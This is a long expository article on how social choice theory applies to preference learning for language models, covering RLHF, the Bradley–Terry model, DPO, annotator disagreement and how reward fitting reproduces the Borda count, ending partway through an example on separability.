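# Social choice theory and preference learning for language models: Condorcet winners, rank aggregation and strategic manipulation

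## How pairwise judgments become a training signal, and why that is a vote

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A model trained only in this way can continue a paragraph, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgments of its answers. These judgments are often comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better answer.

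People who compare language models' answers often disagree, and training has to turn their comparisons into one standard of what counts as a good answer. Any procedure that does this acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one collective decision, with elections as the standard case. We can use it to work out which voting rule a training procedure implements and what that rule guarantees.

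### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a broad range of instructions, producing InstructGPT. The procedure has three steps.

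**Collecting comparisons.** Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people whose judgments are used in training. An annotator ranked four to nine responses to one prompt at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a function *r* that gives each prompt and response a single number. In practice it is itself a language model, altered to output a score instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that for a fixed prompt the probability of an annotator preferring response *y* to response *z* depends only on the gap between their scores:

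$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. One score per response for everybody is a strong assumption about people who disagree. Training then looks for the function *r* that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss:

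$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, where *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* is the response the annotator chose and *y⁻* is the one they rejected. A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 3.05 if it scores the chosen response 3 points lower. Suppose sixty annotators choose *y* over *z* and forty choose *z* over *y*. The sum has sixty terms that shrink as *r(y)* rises above *r(z)* and forty that grow. The fitted gap is a compromise between them, and the procedure has no other way of dealing with the disagreement.

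**Optimising the language model.** The last step adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is now a policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

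The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies coincide. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model, whose scores are only an estimate of what annotators like. A small β lets the policy chase reward, and a large one holds it close to where it began. (Some authors put 1/β where β stands here, which reverses the reading.)

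A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces the derivation. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives *r(x,y)* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z(x)*. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses. The logistic loss therefore needs no reward model at all, only the policy's own probabilities:

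$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO saves a lot of engineering, but it is still a vote. It fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons and resolves disagreement inside the policy instead of in a separate scoring function.

### How much training still rests on comparisons

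Since InstructGPT in 2022, the field has added other training signals. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no one has to compare responses. Comparisons matter most where no such check exists. For those domains, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision, pairwise preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria against which a judge scores a response). The two overlap a good deal. Researchers have generated preference data from rubrics and learned rubrics from preference data, and the rubric-based reward model in *C2* (2026) still starts from 5,000 binary preferences. The experiments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) use only pairwise preference data. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone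 can download.

It is much harder to establish how many of these comparisons come from people rather than AI models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he has kept current into 2026, Lambert describes preference data as the engine of this kind of training and says that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. He also reports that many new projects use AI feedback instead of human data, and that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It is therefore fairly certain that comparisons are still widely used, but any figure for the human share would be a guess.

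AI feedback replaces the human voter with a language model but leaves the voting procedure mostly unchanged. One stage of Anthropic's constitutional AI method gives a language model a prompt, some written principles and two responses labelled A and B. The probabilities the model assigns to answering A or B become a training label for the reward model, and the rest of the pipeline is as described above. It remains unclear whose preferences these labels reflect, since people chose the principles and trained the judge.

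### The parts of the election

The correspondence with an election goes part by part.

| In an election | In preference learning |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator |
| Candidate | Response to a fixed prompt |
| All the ballots together | Profile: all annotators' preferences over the responses |
| Vote share in a two-way contest | Pairwise share, *P(y ≻ z)*: the fraction of annotators who prefer *y* to *z* |
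| Lead in a two-way contest | Majority margin: *P(y ≻ z)* minus *P(z ≻ y)* |
| Method of counting | The fitting procedure that turns comparisons into scores |

A pairwise share of 0.6, for instance, is a majority margin of 0.2. The symbol *P(y ≻ z)* is used both for the pairwise share, which is a fact about a population of annotators, and for the Bradley–Terry formula's prediction from two scores, which can be wrong.

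A small example is enough to show most of what can happen. Five annotators consider three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Three of them rank A over B over C. The other two rank B over C over A. The pairwise shares are:

- A over B: 0.6
- A over C: 0.6
- B over C: 1.0

### Error or difference of values

Engineers usually think of the logistic loss as statistics rather than voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a true reward function, which human preferences reflect with some noise. On that assumption, the two dissenting annotators are mistaken about A, and more labels will reveal the truth. But the two may want something different from an answer, in which case more labels only measure the 60–40 split more precisely and don't settle what the model should do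 about it.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should answer that question openly, with methods from social choice, because the existing pipeline already settles it in a way that is hard to see. No way of counting votes is neutral. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting methods each put a different option first. They also sketch an alternative in which a jury ranks the responses to each prompt and an explicit voting rule, chosen in advance, combines the rankings before any reward model sees them. They expect this kind of care to make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate answers on factual matters, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. That benefit would hold even if every disagreement came from a mistake rather than a difference in values.

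The usual data do not show how much of the disagreement between annotators is about values. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Random pairs of annotators would agree at about that rate if every comparison split them about 84 to 16, which looks like ordinary carelessness. They would also agree at about that rate if 45% of comparisons were unanimous and the other 55% split the group evenly, which looks like two camps. Repeated labels on the same comparison would separate the two cases, but most comparisons received only one label because of cost. A single label does not show whether the annotator made a mistake, was tired or disagreed after careful thought. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists tiredness among the reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference.

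The statistical reading is reasonable where people mostly want the same thing, and RLHF has worked well there. It fits poorly for prompts about politics, religion or how to live. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast the best way to explain a mathematics problem with the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory, and suggest that different kinds of choice may call for different voting rules. The case for social choice requires only that some disagreement comes from people wanting different things. Whichever reading is right, the fitting procedure turns a profile into an ordering of responses, so one can ask which voting rule it computes.

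### Where the comparison with elections is loose

An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and social choice theory commonly assumes that every voter ranks all of them. For language model training data, by contrast, Dai and Fleisig stress that the possible prompts and responses are endless, that each annotator sees a small subset of them, and that nothing guarantees which annotators judge which responses. Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs, so a full profile of 40 annotators would take 1,440 pairwise judgments. Ouyang and colleagues would typically have had only 36, all from one annotator. Developers therefore almost never observe the full profile that the theory assumes.

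Many theorems about reward learning assume that the pairwise shares are fully known. Failures proved under this assumption are serious because more data of the same kind will not fix them, but guarantees are less useful because they may not hold when data is sparse.

The output also differs, because an election needs a winner, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes three ways the model has to generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Ouyang and colleagues provide a little evidence on the last of these. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the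 groups used for training. The drop is small, but all the groups came from one pool of contractors whom the researchers had screened partly for agreement with themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that pool.

Because of these differences, not all the classical requirements on voting rules carry over unchanged. Some have no clear meaning for a scoring function, and others need new definitions that cover unseen responses and unseen voters. A new definition can depart from the original requirement. For example, Dai and Fleisig propose a version of majority preference that compares average rewards across the population, but an average can go against the majority when the minority has stronger preferences.

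Finally, users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. The exact solution given earlier shows one reason. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and 60% of annotators prefer the first, the Bradley–Terry fit to that pair alone gives a score gap of about 0.4. With β equal to 1, the optimised policy produces the first response one and a half times as often as the second, which reproduces the 60–40 split. With β equal to 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so the policy rarely produces the response that 40% of annotators preferred.

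## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about a population

Engineers mostly use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit scores, but it also assumes that, for any one prompt, a single set of scores accounts for the share of people who prefer one response to the other in every pair. If this assumption is true of the population, most disputes in voting theory are irrelevant to reward learning.

### If one set of scores fits

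The claim is easiest to read in terms of odds. A share of *P* corresponds to odds of *P* to 1 − *P*, and under Bradley–Terry the logarithm of the odds is the gap between two scores:

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ z)}{1 - P(y \succ z)} = r(y) - r(z)$$

Score gaps add along a chain of comparisons, so the log-odds also add and the odds multiply. If two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B (odds of 2 to 1) and two-thirds prefer B to C, the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1, which is a share of 80%. With nine responses, eight score gaps determine all 36 pairwise shares.

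Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons sum to zero. Majorities therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three log-odds would be positive. The shares also satisfy a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity, defined in *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (Achab, Korba and Clémençon, 2018). If A beats or ties B and B beats or ties C, then A's share against C is at least as large as A's share against B and B's share against C. Equivalently, if one response beats another, it does at least as well as the other against every third response.

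Three well-known voting rules then give the same ranking. Suppose *y* has a higher reward than *z*.

- The Borda order ranks responses by their average pairwise share. It puts *y* higher, because *y* does better than *z* against every third response and also wins their direct contest.
- The Copeland order counts majority wins. A response beats exactly those with lower rewards, so this count follows the rewards too.
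- The Kemeny order is the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. The reward order sides with the majority on every pair, and no ranking can do better than that.

Ignoring sampling error, the choice of voting rule matters only when the Bradley–Terry claim is false. Even then, the three orders agree if strong stochastic transitivity holds and there are no ties. The preferences of the five annotators in the previous section violate this condition. A beats B with 60% of the votes and B beats C with 100%, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to get 100% against C, but A gets only 60%. With these preferences, Borda ranks B first and Copeland ranks A first.

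The claim also matters for estimation. Statisticians have shown that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the model, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests for a wider family of models, in which the share is some increasing function of a score gap. They report that researchers rarely check this assumption and that violations are common. With their own tests, they found substantial intransitivity in real data.

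### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that annotators "follow Bradley–Terry" may mean any of the following:

- Each annotator is a noisy chooser. Annotator *i* has personal scores *uᵢ* and picks *y* over *z* with probability σ(*uᵢ(y)* − *uᵢ(z)*).
- All annotators share one reward, so that *uᵢ* is the same function for everybody.
- One reward fits the pooled shares, whatever the individuals behind them are like.

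Noisy choosers who share a reward will always produce pooled shares that fit the Bradley–Terry model, but a good fit does not show that annotators share a reward. For example, fifteen annotators might each have a fixed ranking of A, B and C and apply it without error. Six rank A over B over C, three rank A over C over B, three rank B over A over C, and the remaining three possible rankings have one supporter each. Ten of the fifteen prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to C. The odds are 2, 2 and 4 to 1, which fit the model perfectly even though the annotators disagree and make no errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a general version, in which all the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. If annotators' personal biases follow a logistic distribution across the population, the shares take the Bradley–Terry form.

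A good fit is therefore not evidence that annotators want the same thing or that the dissenters are mistaken. Annotators who shared one set of scores but judged noisily would produce exactly the same three shares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise comparisons alone cannot do it. In the example, asking each person about all three pairs would be enough to tell the two populations apart. The fifteen annotators with fixed rankings would never give circular answers, while noisy annotators with shared scores would do so about 18% of the time if they judged each pair independently.

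### Mixing choosers breaks the formula

In the next example, every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but two equally large groups have different scores. A score *r* can be written as a strength, *e* raised to the power *r*, so that the odds of choosing one response over another are the ratio of their strengths. The strengths of A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1 for the first group, and 1, 9 and 3 for the second.

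| | First group | Second group | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.575 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The pooled log-odds are 0.30 for B over A and 0.30 for A over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they should add up to the log-odds of B over C, giving 0.60, or a share of 65%. The actual share is 75%, with log-odds of 1.10. No single set of scores reproduces the whole table, although a separate set for each group reproduces that group's column exactly. Adding a third group of the same size, with strengths 3, 1 and 9 for A, B and C, creates a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a pooled share of 53%.

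The problem arises because pooling comparisons averages the groups' probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of score differences. Averaging the groups' log-odds instead would give a Bradley–Terry population whose scores are the averages of the groups' scores. Those averages are arguably the right target. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the best way to align a single policy to a mixed population is to use the average reward across user types. Doing so requires information about the annotators that anonymous comparisons do not contain, but the paper finds that even minimal information helps.

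If developers ignore the mixture, the fitted reward may not match anyone's preferences. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a toy example of two annotators with strong, opposed preferences. Where they disagree, each response wins about half of the pooled comparisons, as it would if both annotators were indifferent, and the fitted model matches neither annotator. *MiCRo* (2025) instead models the data as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry groups whose weights depend on the prompt.

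### What a richer reward model can fix

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work out how much of the misfit a more capable reward model can remove. They assume that each chooser follows a Bradley–Terry model and that choosers can differ from one another in any way. The reward model turns each response into a list of numerical features, called its representation, and then computes a score from those features.

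Dong and colleagues compare the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled share. The difference is exactly the sum of two parts, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss is the information lost when the model gives distinguishable responses the same features. The agreement cost is the remaining distance between the pooled shares given those features and the shares implied by the scores.

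Their example has three responses in a cycle, where two-thirds of the annotators prefer each response to the next. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.1, but any set of scores would make them sum to zero. If the features cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the model must predict that 50% of annotators prefer the first, when the true share is 33%. If the features distinguish all three responses, the model can assign them any scores, but no scores fit all three shares. More data would not help, because the example already uses the exact shares.

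They also prove that adding features never increases the error from merged responses and never decreases a lower bound on the loss caused by cycles. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as features were added. Total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so they conclude that very small and very large representations can both be suboptimal.

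With unlimited data and exact fitting, adding features to a reward model cannot raise its lowest achievable loss, because the extra features can go unused. If an intermediate size is best, the cause must be something like limited data or imperfect optimisation. The decomposition holds whether or not an intermediate size is best. It shows that as reward models improve, a growing part of their remaining error may be disagreement between annotators that no score can represent.

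### Votes as evidence

A misfit is a statistical nuisance if dissenting annotators are mistaken, but a political problem if they want something different. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of the case where dissenters are mistaken in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. With 11 voters, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 98% of the time.

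With more than two options the voters are estimating a true ranking. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out the assumptions: all rankings are equally likely beforehand, each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p* above one half, and voters err independently. The judgments on different pairs must also be independent. Suppose there are *M* judgments in all and a candidate ranking contradicts *d* of them. If that ranking is the true one, the probability of seeing exactly these votes is

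$$p^{M-d}(1-p)^{d} = p^{M}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}$$

The fraction in brackets is below one, so each further contradiction lowers the probability. For every *p* above one half, the most likely true ranking is therefore the Kemeny ranking, the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) credits the extension to any number of options to Peyton Young in 1995.

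The answer changes if one wants only the best response. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) reports Young's finding that with enough noise, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. Of the five annotators in the previous section, three ranked A over B over C and two ranked B over C over A. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 4 of their 15 pairwise judgments, fewer than any other ranking. If annotators judge pairs correctly 70% of the time, A has a 62% probability of being the best response and B has 37%. If they are right only 55% of the time, B leads by 44% to 40%, because many rankings are then almost equally probable and those with B on top are together more probable than those with A on top.

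So the likelihood argument supports a voting rule only in combination with a theory of how people err. Condorcet's theory makes all pairs equally hard to judge, whereas Bradley–Terry makes close pairs harder. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) shows that if votes are independent given the truth, some common rules are not maximum-likelihood estimates under any theory of error. If votes can depend on one another, every rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some theory.

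### A factual question and a moral one

Suppose a prompt asks which of two cities has more inhabitants, and annotators split 60–40 over the answer. The question has a correct answer, so it makes sense to collect more votes or check a census. Having a model give the minority's answer 40% of the time for the sake of fairness would make it wrong more often. The evidential reading is weak, however, when annotators share a misconception. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding votes lowers that further.

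Now suppose the prompt asks which of two people a runaway car should hit, and annotators again split 60–40. Condorcet's arithmetic again makes it nearly certain that a large majority is right. That certainty depends entirely on the premise that each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, and there is no answer key to test the premise against. Even someone who believes that moral questions have true answers may have no reason to accept it. Without the premise, we still have to decide how to treat two groups who want different things. Social choice theory approaches this through axioms, which are requirements that a rule should meet whatever the votes are. Axioms work poorly for the city question, because a rule that treats all annotators alike gives no extra weight to the one who looked up the census.

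Systematic error and conflicting values can produce the same statistical pattern in comparison data, so it takes outside information to tell them apart. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry choosers to comparisons of city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes and the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. Fitting human answers to the Moral Machine took the equivalent of about 2.6 separate orderings, as one would expect from people with different values. But most of the study concerns language models, and fitting some of their choices took several orderings even for plain facts. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for city populations.

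Some of that information exists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a dataset of safety judgments in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement, which random slips would not produce. In the paper's own study, experts rated the safety of AI responses on mental health, and the paper attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms.

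### Annotators with no settled preference

Both readings assume that an annotator's answer expresses a belief or a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often expresses neither. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

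Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a prompt is). They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, the main analysis gives 20%, but a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs gives 55%, so the true rate is unclear.

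One PRISM annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing, though the PluriHarms wording test used only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference to report, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, the proportions can't be generalized to all annotations.

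Their most quoted result is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If that is right, inconsistency does not average out, and it makes the collective judgment more permissive.

The measure behind these two numbers is weaker than the retests. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. An annotator who draws sharp but reasonable distinctions within a theme therefore counts as inconsistent. The simulation in the appendix drew five annotators per prompt. Using only consistent annotators flipped 17 verdicts relative to the full pool, and using only inconsistent ones flipped 11. Some verdicts therefore flip whichever half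 one keeps, and the appendix does not show how the 18.6% follows from these counts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

The harm that non-attitudes do to a reward model depends on their pattern. Suppose half of all answers are coin flips and the other half come from people whose choices follow Bradley–Terry with strengths 9, 3 and 1 for responses A, B and C. The pooled shares are 62.5% for A over B, 62.5% for B over C and 70% for A over C. Given the first two shares, Bradley–Terry would require the third to be 73.5%. The model therefore doesn't fit the pooled answers, but the ranking of the responses is unchanged, because coin flips move every share towards one half but never past it. Answers that follow the wording or the order of presentation can move a share past one half and change which response wins.

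## Rank aggregation: the voting rule hidden in reward learning

A reward model turns annotators' answers into scores, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. Rank aggregation is the general problem of combining many people's rankings into one. A Bradley–Terry fit solves it in the same way as the Borda count, one of the oldest voting methods, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. This holds even when no set of scores fits the pairwise shares, which is the only case where the choice of voting rule can make a difference.

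### Three counts of the same five ballots

Of the five annotators introduced earlier, three rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A.

Borda's method gives a response one point for every response that an annotator ranks below it. A gets 6 points, two from each of three annotators and none from the other two. B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. Dividing by 10, the maximum possible, gives Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Each score is also the response's average share of the votes in its pairwise comparisons. For example, B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%.

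On Copeland's count of majority wins, A has two, B has one and C has none.

The Kemeny ranking, as noted earlier, is A, B, C, which contradicts the fewest of the annotators' 15 pairwise judgments. The full count is:

| Ranking | Judgments contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, A, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| A, C, B | 9 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 11 |

Copeland and Kemeny therefore put A first, and Borda puts B first. A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, while B loses to A but beats C unanimously. That unanimous win puts B ahead under Borda, which counts the size of each win. Copeland counts only whether a response won. B stays ahead on Borda points as long as more than 80% of annotators prefer it to C. Which rule the training computes doesn't settle whether a rule should rank another response above one that beats every rival.

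### Why the fit follows Borda

Take a single prompt with *n* responses. Suppose that the developer knows every pairwise share, gives every pair the same weight and lets each response have whatever score fits best. The logistic loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where the sum covers both orders of each pair.

The derivative of log σ(*t*) is 1 − σ(*t*). For each rival *z*, the score *r(y)* appears in two terms, one for the annotators who prefer *y* and one for those who prefer *z*. Their derivatives add up to

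$$-P(y \succ z)\big[1 - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] + P(z \succ y)\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

The two shares sum to one, so this simplifies to σ(*r(y)* − *r(z)*) − *P(y ≻ z)*, the predicted share minus the actual share. Adding up over all rivals gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every response. The shares the model predicts for a response must therefore have the same sum as its actual shares, even if every individual prediction is wrong. That sum is (*n* − 1) times the response's Borda score.

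It remains to compare two responses. Their sums run over slightly different rivals, because each leaves out the response itself. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides fills the gap:

$$(n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(y) + \tfrac{1}{2} = f\big(r(y)\big), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{\text{all } z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

The function *f* is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

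Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set *r(A)* to 0. Solving the zero-derivative equations numerically for the five annotators then gives *r(B)* of about 0.31 and *r(C)* of about −1.24.

| | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. All three predictions are off by about 18 points. The errors are the same size because each of the three responses is in two contests, and its two errors must cancel. B's predicted shares, for example, average 70%, the same as its actual shares.

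### When the proof applies

The proof needs a finite minimum, which does not always exist. For example, if a response never loses, raising its score always lowers the loss. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the exact condition, using a graph with an arrow from *y* to *z* whenever someone chose *y* over *z*. A finite best fit exists if and only if, within each connected group of responses, the arrows lead from any response to any other. The five-annotator example meets this condition even though nobody prefers C to B, because arrows lead from C to A and from A to B.

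Where the condition fails, a small penalty on large scores ensures that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which adds λ*r(y)* to the derivative. The function that links scores to Borda scores is still increasing, so both give the same ranking.

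The proof also requires that each response's score can vary independently of the others. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, and if the model is too restricted, the fitted scores can reverse even a unanimous preference.

### An old result and a new setting

Halpern and colleagues trace the zero-derivative condition to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it, as did Ford. All four assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the shares. Under that assumption the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny orders coincide, so the result had little relevance to voting. Anderson and colleagues later stated the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

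They added a broader idea of who the voters are. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the annotator's momentary errors, or the criterion specified in the instructions. The theorem applies to all of these, with the hidden contexts as voters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes it worth either twice its number or nothing. The average value therefore keeps rising up to 1. The Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold, because an option above the threshold is worth nothing half the time and then loses to nearly every option below the threshold. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average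 values.

Their experiment with language models used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some comparisons ask which response is more helpful and others ask which is less harmful. The prompts tend to reveal which criterion the annotators used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. Almost any compromise between the two criteria would produce a figure between the first two, so the artificial data are better evidence for Borda in particular. The experiment does show that reward learning can aggregate judgments made under two different sets of instructions.

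Their remedy is to give each response a distribution of possible scores and judge it by the low end. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Developers can also combine preferences with an explicit voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two systems that learned from pairwise comparisons, one of which used such a rule. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate model to each stakeholder of a food charity and combined the models' predictions with a Borda count. Freedman and colleagues instead asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers to help set priorities in a kidney exchange.

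### Sampling decides who wins

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with. Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a language model, which produces some answers more often than others. If they sample both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, the proof still holds, with frequent opponents counting for more. The Borda score is then the probability that a response beats a randomly sampled one, counting a comparison with itself as a tie.

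Suppose the language model produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10% of the time. Everyone's preferences are the same as before, but B is compared less often with C, a weak opponent. A's score is now 0.555 and B's is 0.505, so A comes first. When A and B are equally common, B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

Other sampling schemes break the link to Borda. In the likelihood that Noothigattu and colleagues analyse, each pair counts as often as it appears in the data. If some pairs appear more often than others, the function *f* is no longer the same for every response, and the last step of the proof fails. In the five-annotator example, suppose the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. A and B then get equal scores. With four times as many, B's score is about 0.19 below A's. A developer who collects extra labels on the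 most closely contested pair can therefore change the winner even if the shares stay the same.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that one reassuring property survives uneven sampling. An extra comparison that *y* wins against *z* never lowers *y*, or raises *z*, relative to any other response. Separability does not survive. This is the requirement that if two datasets each rank *y* above *z*, the merged dataset does so too. A small example shows how it fails. Annotators compare *y* and *z* only with a third response, in two batches:

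| Wins against the third response | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Second batch | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Merged | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 |

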